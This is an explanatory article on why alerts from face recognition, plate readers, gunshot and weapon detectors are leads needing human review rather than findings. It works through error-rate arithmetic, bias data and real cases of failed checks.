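# Human review of AI alerts in surveillance and enforcement: why an alert is a lead and not a finding

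## What is an AI alert, and what does treating it as a lead mean?

An AI alert is an automated system's notice that a person, object or event may match what someone set the system to look for. Police forces, benefit offices, tax authorities, road agencies and shops use such systems. Some compare faces with a list of wanted people, some read number plates or listen for gunfire, and some compare one agency's record of a person's income with another's. An alert from any of these systems can lead to enforcement action, meaning a step that burdens a person, such as a stop, an arrest, a fine, a ban or the loss of a benefit.

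Police forces that publish rules on face recognition tend to treat an alert as a lead, which justifies further inquiry but does not by itself justify action against anyone. Action requires a finding, which is a conclusion of fact that an official is entitled to act on. Human review comes between the alert and the finding, when a person with the power to reject the alert checks it.

### From the camera to the street

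An invented case shows where the decisions are made. Police park a camera van on a shopping street and load a watchlist, which holds 1,800 images of people the system should look for. One image shows Daniel Reeve, who missed a court date. A man in a grey coat walks past the van.

The camera records him, though glare, rain, a hat or a downward glance can spoil the picture. Software finds the face in the video and turns its features into a string of numbers, called a template. It compares this template with the template of every image on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score for how alike the two faces are. The picture of Reeve gets the highest score, 58. The police have set the threshold at 55, so the system sends an alert. If the score had been 54, the system would have sent no alert and no officer would have known about the comparison.

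The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the national glossary for live face recognition in England and Wales, gives separate names to the two people who handle an alert. The operator runs the system and considers its alerts. The engagement officer, on the street, decides with the operator's help whether to approach the person. Their joint assessment is called adjudication, and they are supposed to weigh the lighting, the person's pose and the known weaknesses of the algorithm as well as the two pictures. If the operator concludes that the faces differ, the College counts a false alert and no one is approached. Here the faces look alike, so the officer walks over and asks the man his name. He produces a driving licence in another name, with a photograph that is plainly his. The College calls this a "confirmed false alert", and the man leaves.

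The College calls an alert that survives adjudication a "true alert" before anyone has spoken to the person, so "true" means only that somebody has judged two pictures to show the same face. According to a document published by a UK Parliament committee, the officer decides whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to engage, and only then what action to take, if any. Different people may make the first and last of these decisions. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, for example, staff monitored cameras on lampposts remotely while officers in the street made the stops, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

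### Thresholds and similarity scores

The police set the threshold, and only comparisons that meet it reach a human reviewer. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, explains in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that a lower setting produces more possible matches, including more wrong ones, while a higher setting misses more wanted people.

*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. Testers used video of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about 4,000 walks in all, and ran it against a very large watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs. They counted how often the software found the volunteers when their pictures were on the list, and treated any alert on a volunteer as a false positive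 when they were not. The last two columns give the laboratory's estimates for watchlists closer to those the police use.

| Threshold | Walks by listed people that produced a correct alert | False alerts in the test | Expected false alerts, 18,000 images | Expected false alerts, 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 people | 1 in 8,300 people |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
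| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 removed every false alert, but it also increased the share of listed people the software missed from about one in sixteen to about one in six. Laboratory tests can't determine which error is worse, because that depends on who is on the list and what officers will do when an alert arrives.

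The table also shows why a similarity score is not a probability. With 1,800 images on the watchlist, about one stranger in 57,000 will score 55 or higher against at least one of them. With 18,000 images, about one in 5,700 will reach the same score, because each passer-by is compared with ten times as many images. The chance that an alert is wrong also depends on how many listed people come down the street. If none do, every alert that day is wrong, whatever its score.

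Scores from different products also don't share a scale. The Corsight thresholds in the table run from 45 to 63. Software from the Japanese firm NEC, which London's Metropolitan Police use, scores from 0 to 1, and Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* quotes the force as saying it has used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024. In an affidavit published by NACDL (2019), the American association of criminal defence lawyers, the researcher Clare Garvie described US systems that showed scores as whole numbers out of an unknown total, and others that showed percentages, such as "Match 96.03%". Such a percentage measures how alike two pictures are on the manufacturer's own scale, so a man's brother might score nearly as high as he does. A detective could easily misread it as a 96 per cent chance of having the right man. Guidance from the US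 Department of Justice, since archived, urged agencies to set a minimum threshold and to think carefully about whether users should see the scores at all.

Searches of old footage usually return a candidate list, a ranked set of similar faces. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) explained in an earlier evaluation that such a search has two settings: how many top matches to return, and how high a face must score to be included. If the user relies on the first setting alone, the list is always full. Under South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Policy Document for the use of Retrospective Facial Recognition Technology (RFR)*, the software returns the 50 most similar images. Garvie put the New York list at 200 or more. Almost everybody on a list of that length must be the wrong person, and if the police have never photographed the right person, the list will still have someone else at the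 top.

### The main kinds of system

Police in Britain use face recognition in three ways. Retrospective face recognition compares a probe image, the picture of an unknown person, with stored photographs after an event. Forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, whose pictures come from arrests, according to the Home Office's factsheet, also titled *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Live face recognition, the kind in the Reeve example, compares people with a watchlist as they pass. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it by March 2026, according to a briefing from POST, Parliament's science and technology office. With officer-initiated face recognition, an officer who is already dealing with someone photographs them with a phone app to identify them. It began in Wales and is spreading. Merseyside Police told Liberty Investigates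 that they had used it on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area (*Police expand use of facial recognition apps*).

Other systems look for things or events. A licence plate reader photographs passing vehicles, turns each plate into text and compares it with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Gunshot detectors use a network of microphones and software that classifies a bang as gunfire or something else and locates it from the times the sound reached each microphone. Weapon detectors search camera images for the shape of a gun, or scan people walking through an entrance for suspicious objects. Traffic cameras measure speed or record vehicles crossing a red light, and newer ones pick out drivers who seem to be holding a phone.

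In data matching, a benefit or tax agency compares its own records with those of employers, banks or other agencies, and the program flags people whose entries disagree. The newest systems combine video with a language model. An operator types a description, such as a person climbing a fence at night, and the software flags footage that seems to fit, or it writes a sentence describing the scene that reads like a witness's account even though no person witnessed it.

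### Three questions inside one alert

An official who acts on an alert is deciding whether the event happened, who was involved and whether it was an offence, often without separating these questions.

Suppose a shop's video system flags a customer for putting a razor in a coat pocket, and a face search on the footage then returns a name. Three questions remain: whether the object was a razor, whether the name is right, and whether the customer stole anything. The object may have been the customer's own phone, and only the footage, the shelf and the till records can settle that. The name may belong to someone who merely looks like the customer. Even if the alert and the name are both right, the customer may have paid for the razor at another counter, or forgotten it and turned back at the door. Strong evidence on one question does not help answer the others. For example, a near-perfect face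 match identifies the person in the footage but does not show whether that person stole anything.

Each kind of system mainly helps answer one of the three questions. A gunshot detector, if it is right, shows that a shot was fired, but not who fired it or whether it was lawful. A plate reader identifies a vehicle's plate, not its driver, and the list used to check the plate may be out of date. For example, the owner of a stolen car may have recovered it weeks ago. A speed camera comes closer to showing both that something happened and that it was an offence, since driving above the limit is usually an offence in itself, but it may not show who was driving. In data matching, the error can concern any of the three questions. The flagged income may never have existed, it may belong to someone with the same name, or the claimant may have reported it correctly to an office that failed to record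 it.

Face recognition helps with the question of who someone is, but its results can also suggest answers to the other questions without supporting them. The candidates in a British retrospective search are there because police once arrested them. They all have custody photographs, so having one does not make any candidate a more likely match than the others. An investigator who sees an old custody photograph beside a picture from a crime scene may still feel that the record makes the match more likely.

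### Lead and finding, intelligence and evidence

Police distinguished leads from findings long before they had AI alerts. They separate intelligence, which helps them decide what to do next, from evidence, which proves something to a court. The College of Policing's *Intelligence management* defines information as data from any source, including technology, and intelligence as information that someone has evaluated and assessed for risk so that it can assist decisions. By these definitions, a raw alert is only information until a person has evaluated it and assessed it for risk.

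Intelligence can be accurate but unusable as proof. Police Professional's *Defining intelligence* gives the British example of intercepted communications, which the police may gather under warrant but can hardly ever disclose or rely on in court. Officers who learn of a drug delivery from a tapped call can watch the address, but to convict anyone they need evidence from what they see there. A face match needs similar caution for a different reason, which is that the match itself may be wrong. Officers can still use it to decide where to look, then prove the point from what they find. The College of Policing's *Intelligence strategy* lists the Police National Database as an intelligence source alongside informants and listening devices, and the Home Office's factsheet describes a retrospective match as "only ever one piece of intelligence".

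American agencies use the word "lead" where British agencies use "intelligence". The New York City police policy *Facial Recognition* (2026) calls a possible match "an investigative lead only", which by itself does not justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Use of Facial Recognition* forbids officers to arrest or even identify anyone, including witnesses and victims, solely on the basis of a match. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* requires the centre to attach a warning, in capital letters, to every result it sends out, stating that the result is not a positive identification.

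A lead permits an official to investigate further, for example by looking up records, collecting more footage, speaking to witnesses and asking where the person was at the time. South Wales and Gwent officers are told to make enquiries that might point away from the person the search identified, which is perhaps the clearest sign that the result is a lead they still have to test. A finding permits enforcement action, such as an arrest. It need not amount to proof at trial, since the law requires less for an arrest than for a conviction, but it must be the official's own conclusion from all the evidence.

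Rules differ on what an officer may do in response to a lead. New York's policy doesn't allow officers to stop someone on a match alone. In Britain, a live alert that passes adjudication is enough for an officer to approach someone and start a conversation. The Home Office treats this as no different from talking to anyone else, but it may feel much more like enforcement to a person stopped on a busy street beside a police van.

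Human agreement does not turn a lead into a finding. In New York, a "possible match candidate" is someone who has come through the software's search, an investigator's visual comparison, peer review, a background investigation and a supervisor's approval, yet the police department still calls the result a lead. Most of those reviewers are looking at the same two faces, so a resemblance that caused the software to return the wrong person may well mislead them too. A finding needs independent evidence, which does not derive from the alert or from the resemblance that caused it, and so could have come out differently if the alert were wrong. A phone record placing the suspect in another city would count, but another opinion on the photographs would not.

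### What is in dispute

Hardly anyone argues that an alert should settle a case by itself, but people disagree about how much checking is enough, and the usual wording of the rules doesn't specify. Read literally, a rule against using a match as the "sole" basis for an arrest would allow an arrest based on a match plus almost anything else. The NYPD writes that it has never arrested anyone solely on a face recognition result, but that could be true even if it required very little additional evidence.

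The other dispute is whether people can do the checking well. The Home Office holds that a trained officer's check makes a wrongful arrest far less likely. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. In November 2026 Britain's police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that retrospective facial recognition results were intelligence and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. Better training might teach investigators that rule. It is less clear that training can cure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it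 oneself, since this can affect officers who know the rule.

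## How often are alerts wrong?

A live face recognition system can correctly ignore 9,999 of every 10,000 people who are not on its watchlist and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Almost everyone who walks past is not on the list, so even a tiny error rate can produce more false alerts than the correct ones produced by the few people who are.

The false positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system wrongly flags, while positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. An officer who receives an alert needs the positive predictive value, but police forces tend to publish something closer to the false positive rate.

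### From an error rate to the chance that an alert is right

Three quantities determine positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (h × w) ÷ (h × w + a × (1 − w))

Here h is the hit rate, the share of passers-by on the watchlist that the system flags, a is the false positive rate, and w is the share of all passers-by who are on the watchlist. The top of the fraction is the number of correct alerts per passer-by, and the bottom is the number of all alerts per passer-by, correct and false.

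Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera that has a hit rate of 90 per cent and gives one false alert per 10,000 people. The table shows how the results change with the number of listed people in the crowd.

| Listed people who pass | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | about 10 | 95% |
| 20 | 18 | about 10 | 64% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 10 | 15% |
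| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

The software and its settings are the same in every row, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the same false positive rate for all four crowds. But an officer should trust alerts from the first crowd far more than alerts from the third.

Police can increase the share of correct alerts by raising the threshold or by putting the camera where listed people are likely to be. A longer watchlist may not increase that share, because it puts more listed people in the crowd but also gives the system more images to wrongly match with each passer-by. These effects roughly cancel out if the added people are as likely to walk past as those already listed. Adding people who live far away produces more false alerts and hardly any correct ones.

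### Why a larger database produces more false matches

The false positive rate for a passer-by depends on how many comparisons the software makes. Call the chance of a false match in one comparison f. The chance of avoiding one is then 1 − f, and the chance of avoiding one in all N comparisons is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

a = 1 − (1 − f)^N

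With a one-in-a-million false match rate and a million faces in the database, a person who isn't in the database has a 63 per cent chance of triggering a false alert. With 18,000 faces, the chance is 1.8 per cent, or about one person in 56. When the false match rate multiplied by the number of faces is small, the chance of a false alert is nearly proportional to the number of faces. This is why ten times as many images gave ten times as many expected false alerts in the National Physical Laboratory's estimates for Corsight's software. These calculations are approximate because they treat comparisons as independent, while real databases contain brothers, cousins and several pictures of the same man.

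The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, a search for someone who isn't in the database would produce about 19 false matches on average. A system that always returns a fixed number of candidates will fill the list with lookalikes for such a search, and a larger database tends to supply closer ones. Closer lookalikes are harder for human reviewers to rule out, and reviewers may already be poor at comparing unfamiliar faces.

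### Live face recognition on the street

Live systems now make far fewer than one error per million comparisons. In Australia's first live trial, police put cameras in 43 places between June and October 2026. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reports 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts, 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. The force put the error rate at 0.00065 per cent and called this a sign of high accuracy.

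That percentage is the nine errors divided by all the faces scanned. Dividing them by the number of alerts gives 3.1 per cent, nearly 5,000 times as much. Both calculations are correct. The first estimates the risk that a passer-by will be wrongly flagged, about one in 153,000, and the second estimates how often an alert identifies the wrong person. The force's figure is little help in deciding whether to trust an alert, because it would have been the same if the system had sent only nine alerts and all of them had been wrong.

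The trial produced nine false alerts, far fewer than critics expected. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026), a digital rights group, condemned the trial the day after it began. According to IT Brief Australia, the group gave the example of a 0.1 per cent false positive rate, which would produce 100 false alarms in a crowd of 100,000. At that rate, the trial would have produced about 1,400 false alerts. The group was right that small rates matter in large crowds, but the rate in its example was about 150 times the trial's actual rate.

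Adam Andreotta, who studies AI ethics at Curtin University, argues in RTRFM's *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions* (2026) that the trial should be judged by how well innocent people are protected when the system is wrong, not by how often it is right. Neither error rate measures this protection. The results also don't show how many listed people the system missed, because no one knows how many walked past.

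A correct alert may also lead to something short of an arrest. The Western Australian cameras identified ten people whose welfare concerned the police and 146 registered sex offenders, whom officers then spoke to. The published results do not include convictions.

London's results are better still on either measure. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) covers a six-month pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon. More than 470,000 people walked past, officers made 173 arrests, and the system sent one false alert. Officers briefly stopped that person, then let them go.

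The announcement leaves out the total number of alerts, and Statewatch pointed out in June 2026 that the force had not released its full evaluation. However, the force's deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (Metropolitan Police, 2026), allows a partial check. Its 12 entries for the Croydon site from January to March add up to 262,126 faces, 161 alerts and one false alert, so about 0.6 per cent of alerts were wrong. Officers judged three more alerts to be true but never confirmed the person's identity. If all three were wrong, the share would still be only 2.5 per cent.

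The watchlist had about 17,000 entries, so one false alert in those three months is a rate of roughly one in 4.5 billion comparisons. One error is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but at a rate of one in a million, the same cameras would have sent thousands of false alerts.

According to the log, the Croydon cameras scanned 7,720 faces on 9 January and sent nine alerts, one of them false. The force logged a false alert rate of 0.01 per cent, which is false alerts as a share of faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the rate was about 11 per cent.

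Of the 161 Croydon alerts, 89 led to an arrest and 57 ended in no action, for reasons the log does not record. Some of the people may have been under court conditions and found to be obeying them. Commenting on the force's annual report, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2025) had complained that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. An officer may therefore have the right person and still have no grounds to act.

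Two other cases help to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the crowd. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reports that 38 deployments in Essex produced 61 alerts, one of which was wrong. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at railway stations in London and got one alert, which was false.

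| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, June–October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3.1% |
| Croydon, January–March 2026 | 262,126 | 161 | 1 | 1 in 262,000 | 0.6% |
| Essex, October 2023–February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 1 in 383,000 | 1.6% |
| British Transport Police pilot | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | about 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

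Croydon and the railway stations had similar error rates per face, but the alerts in Croydon were far more useful. The cameras there found 160 people whom officers accepted as being on the watchlist, while the cameras at the stations found none. The evidence is weak because each place had only one false alert and the watchlists differed, but the results match what the formula predicts.

These results don't apply to earlier years. South West Londoner, using deployment records, reports that the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. Those figures must be shares of alerts. Current claims that live face recognition in London is mostly wrong rely on old figures.

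A low rate also does not measure how a false alert affects the person it concerns. The Metropolitan Police says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert. But the South West Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents.

### Searches of old footage

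Retrospective searches rarely produce a match in Scotland, even though they start from a crime rather than a crowd. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) counted 4,006 searches by Police Scotland in 2023–24, almost 98 per cent of which gave no match. The 3,813 searches of the Police National Database produced 57 matches or leads. The other 193 used the Child Abuse Image Database, which helps police identify victims and abusers, and produced 24.

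A search that leads nowhere may have failed because the culprit was never in the database, because the picture was poor, or because the operator rejected every candidate, perhaps including the right one, so these results do not mean the error rate was 98 per cent. The commissioner also found that many Scottish custody photographs were too low in resolution for the software to work well.

In the laboratory's test of the software, by contrast, the current Police National Database algorithm returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if that person was in the database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. That condition explains much of the gap, because an investigator with a picture of an unknown burglar doesn't know whether the burglar is in the database. The Scottish figures suggest that most searches don't produce a usable match.

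The low yield also means that an investigator should regard any one candidate as unlikely to be a match. If each of those 3,813 searches had returned 50 images, as searches do in South Wales, operators would have looked at about 190,000 faces to get 57 leads. Some of those leads may also have been wrong. Police Scotland did not track how its matches turned out, so no one can calculate what share were correct.

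### Gunshot alerts

The error rate of gunshot detection is harder to measure, because an officer who finds nothing at the scene can't be sure that no shot was fired. In 2021, Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from the city's ShotSpotter system that the company had classed as probable gunfire between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, or 9.1 per cent.

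A later audit of the same product, published by New York City's comptroller in 2024, gives a more useful breakdown. In June 2023 the police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13 per cent), judged 47 to be unfounded (5 per cent) and could not settle the other 771. The share of alerts caused by real gunfire that month could therefore be anywhere from 13 to 95 per cent. An alert may go unresolved because a gunman picked up the cartridge cases or drove away, or because the sound came from a firework, which leaves no cartridge case.

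The company has advertised an accuracy of 97 per cent, but that figure counts an alert as correct unless a customer reports a mistake, even if officers could not confirm it. The low figures from the two cities can understate accuracy if readers treat every unconfirmed alert as false. Either way, an officer who responds to an alert will usually find no evidence of a crime, and a person who happens to be standing nearby is a weak suspect.

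### Who receives the false alerts

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. According to the Home Office's summary, the Police National Database algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups in its results in a limited set of circumstances. The National Physical Laboratory's full report quantified this at one of the lower threshold settings by measuring how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned someone else.

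| Person searched for | Searches returning a wrong person | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 1 in 25 |
| Black | 5.5% | 1 in 18 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1 in 10 |

The difference matters most when few of the people searched for are in the database. Suppose that 2 in 100 pictures show someone who is in it, and that the software finds 99 per cent of those people in every group. A result would then include the right person about 98 per cent of the time in searches for white people, but about 17 per cent of the time in searches for Black women. An investigator who had learned to trust the software on white suspects would be badly misled by its results for Black women.

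A higher threshold reduces these differences, but it also reduces the number of results. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a replacement from the French firm Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports that the new algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups. Whether people benefit will depend on the settings the police choose.

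The threshold also matters in live systems. When the laboratory tested the NEC software used in London and South Wales in 2023, it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above. Below 0.6, Black people received significantly more false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's setting is 0.64, which is above that level.

When errors are rare, a finding of "no significant difference" between groups is only weak evidence that a system is unbiased. In the Corsight test, the seven false alerts at a threshold of 55 are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference, and at 63 there were no errors to compare. A test of this size therefore reveals least about bias at the settings that best protect people from false alerts.

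The Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts from facial recognition on the street in the year to September 2025, and eight of them involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras. The force's deployment log records how many faces the cameras detected but not their ethnicity. If half the people were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more in ten about one time in 18, which statisticians would not usually call significant. If a third were Black, it would happen about one time in 290, and chance would be a poor explanation. Even then, the algorithm might not be the cause, because a watchlist with many Black men on it gives Black men in the crowd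 more similar faces to be confused with.

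## How should a reviewer check an alert against the footage?

A reviewer should open the original recording and decide whether it supports the alert. This is necessary even when the system has a low error rate, because the rate doesn't identify which alerts are wrong. A full check has nine steps. Police forces and shops already require some of them, and the rest guard against mistakes that reviewers have made or could easily make.

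| Step | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| 1. Open the original recording, not only the cropped still | One frame shows an object at a misleading angle, or the crop hides the surroundings |
| 2. Confirm the camera, the place and the clock | The reviewer watches the wrong scene or the wrong minute |
| 3. Write down what is visible before reading the system's label | The reviewer sees a gun because the word "gun" is on the screen |
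| 4. Watch the time before and after | A harmless action looks like an offence on its own |
| 5. Look for an innocent explanation | Nobody asks what else the object or action could be |
| 6. Compare specific features and note the differences | A general resemblance hides a difference that rules out a match |
| 7. Decide: confirmed, rejected or cannot tell | A doubtful alert passes for a confirmed one |
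| 8. Record the reasons | Nobody can later tell a careful check from a glance |
| 9. Tell everyone who received the alert about a rejection | Someone acts on an alert that a colleague has already rejected |

### Looking beyond the still picture

Many alerts arrive as a single picture, which can mislead even when it is sharp. A phone held edge-on to the camera may look like the barrel of a pistol, and a reviewer who sees only that picture can't know that the person put the phone to their ear a second later.

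Clock errors matter most when a reviewer combines footage with other records. Suppose a shop camera's clock runs 11 minutes fast. A customer pays for a razor at 3.09, but the camera stamps the footage 3.20. Staff look for a payment at 3.20, find none and conclude that the customer stole the razor. They could catch the error by comparing the camera's and the till's times for an event that both recorded.

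Describing what is in the footage before judging the alert helps the reviewer separate what is visible from the software's interpretation. A description such as "long dark object, held in both hands at shoulder height" leaves open whether the object is a rifle. A reviewer who starts from the word "rifle" is more likely to look for features that fit. This step helps less with a gun detector, because the reviewer already knows what the alert is about, but a plain description still makes it easier to think of other objects with the same shape.

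### The clarinet in Florida

The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) describes how a school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown in December 2025 after software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. The software, made by ZeroEyes, searches live video for guns. Trained ZeroEyes employees look at each picture before it goes to the police, and they passed this one. Police heard that a man in camouflage was in the building, holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle. An officer searched classrooms but found no gunman and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer found the student in the band room with his clarinet, wearing a military costume for a Christmas dress-up day.

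Accounts differ on what corrected the mistake. The Post describes a closer look at the picture the company had flagged. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), which also draws on the police report, describes a further review of the school's security cameras. If the Post is right, one group saw a rifle in the picture and another saw a clarinet because they looked more closely. If WKMG is right, the wider footage settled the question. Either way, the footage was good enough to raise serious doubt about the gun, but nobody raised it until police were already searching the school.

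ZeroEyes does not accept that its reviewers made an error. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told the Post that the student seemed to be aiming at a door and that sending police was better than not sending them. He also said that schools want the alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". By that standard, reviewers only had to decide that the object could be a gun, not that it was one. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that reviewers who know seconds may matter will tend to call an object a weapon once a computer has flagged it as a gun. If either explanation is right, reviewers will approve most doubtful images, so an officer should not treat their approval as confirmation of a gun.

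Staff at the school could have known that the boy was dressed for a dress-up day, but a reviewer at the company's headquarters probably did not. WKMG reports that he wore a tactical vest as well as camouflage, which must have made the picture more alarming. A remote reviewer can at least keep a list of objects the software has mistaken for guns. Tyndall Air Force Base, for example, warns that ZeroEyes can confuse tools and equipment with firearms.

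A possible gun in a school may justify sending police before the reviewer has finished checking the footage. The reviewer should then keep checking while the officers travel, and tell them the result as soon as there is one.

### Reading a number plate

A plate alert should be the easiest kind to check, because the reviewer only has to compare a few characters. Several officers still failed to do this in the case of Denise Green, described in *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States.

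San Francisco police trained officers to do two things before stopping a car on a plate reader's alert: look at the plate itself to make sure the camera had read it correctly, and confirm that the plate was on the wanted list. Late one night in March 2009, a reader on a police car misread Green's plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750. The photograph was too dark and blurry to read, and Officer Alberto Esparza couldn't see the plate directly. He had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the alert to others and asked a dispatcher to check the number. The dispatcher confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted and said it belonged to a grey GMC truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus.

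The dispatcher correctly confirmed that the plate number was wanted, but this could not reveal the error because Esparza had supplied the misread number. Checking the wanted list catches a different mistake, an out-of-date entry.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim then saw Green's car and noticed that the first three characters of the plate matched. Up to 26,000 plates in that format begin with the same three characters, and the misread character was the fifth, so checking only the first three could not have revealed the error. Kim followed the car and at one point stopped behind it at a red light with a clear view of the plate, but he did not read the rest of it. At least four officers then drew their guns on Green. Kim handcuffed her on her knees, and officers searched her and her car before he checked the full number. By her account, the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes. Kim later admitted that if he had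 read the whole plate, he would have had no grounds to stop her.

The mismatch between a truck and a Lexus could have come from stolen plates or from a misread plate. The city's lawyers argued that it pointed to further crime, since thieves put stolen plates on other cars, but reading the plate would have separated the two explanations in seconds. 5SOW750 on a Lexus would suggest stolen plates, and 5SOW350 would mean that the camera was wrong. When a reviewer notices something odd about an alert, they should next do whichever check could show that the alert is mistaken.

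A lower court had ruled for the police without a trial, partly because Kim could reasonably have assumed that Esparza had checked the plate. The Ninth Circuit reversed. Esparza had never told anyone he had seen the plate, and no policy made either officer responsible for checking it. The court held that a jury could find the stop unlawful but did not decide the question itself. The city did not dispute that an unconfirmed alert was not enough to justify a stop.

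### Comparing faces

A reviewer should give more weight to a clear difference between two faces than to the general likeness that led the software to match them. A scar or mole that appears in only one picture, or a difference in ear shape, can rule out a match unless lighting, angle, age or make-up could explain it.

Another reason to open the full recording is that the difference between the suspect and the matched person may not be in the face. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a bad face match, when she was eight months pregnant, and detained her for 11 hours. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A reviewer who compared only two cropped faces could not have noticed this.

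Shop staff now make such comparisons too. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, used live face recognition in 25 shops from February to September 2024 to spot people whom those shops had listed for earlier offences. Two trained employees were supposed to verify every match before anyone acted on it. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*, the cameras made almost 226 million scans, many of the same people, and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these, or 69 per cent.

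Some of the other 534 alerts may have been correct, since some shoppers may have left before anyone could check. Even so, three in ten is a large share to leave unconfirmed, given that police in Western Australia found only about 3 per cent of their alerts to be wrong. Poor images may be part of the reason. The shops took watchlist images from their own security cameras, and the commissioner's report said the company should have checked for low-quality images before the trial began.

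RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that, despite human checks, staff approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave. The inquiry attributed all nine cases to human error. That description is fair but incomplete, because the human check exists to catch the software's mistakes, and a failed check does not mean that the software was right.

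Nine mistakes are about 0.5 per cent of all alerts. A shopper would want to know how many approaches were mistaken, and the shops' notes were too poor to say. Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, quotes the inquiry's breakdown:

| What the shops' notes showed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Staff approached someone without two people verifying the match, or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person | up to 13 |
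| Unclear whether the person was a match and whether staff approached them | 70 |
| Staff approached the person but did not record whether the match was right | 31 |
| Unclear status of the match and of any approach | 3 |

Sagen, who opposes the technology, adds these up to 117 potential failures of the check. That total treats missing notes as mistakes. The notes support a weaker conclusion, which is still uncomfortable for the company. Staff made at least nine wrong approaches, and nobody can tell what happened in 104 more cases.

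Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman shopping in Rotorua, was one of the people staff wrongly approached. They told her that the shop had banned her. By her account in Waatea News' *Facial recognition fails tech and ethics tests* (2024), they were looking at a phone picture of a different Māori woman, who was wearing a cap. A cap hides the hair and part of the forehead, so the picture gave staff less to compare. Solomon showed them identification and told them they had the wrong person, but they did not change their minds, according to 1News' *Rotorua mother wrongly identified by supermarket as a thief* (2024). They should have treated her identification as a reason to check again.

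Staff can also confirm an alert correctly and then approach the wrong customer, because the person on the screen has moved to another aisle. Careful review of the footage doesn't prevent this, so whoever approaches the customer needs the picture from that day's alert, showing the person's clothes, and should compare it with the customer before speaking.

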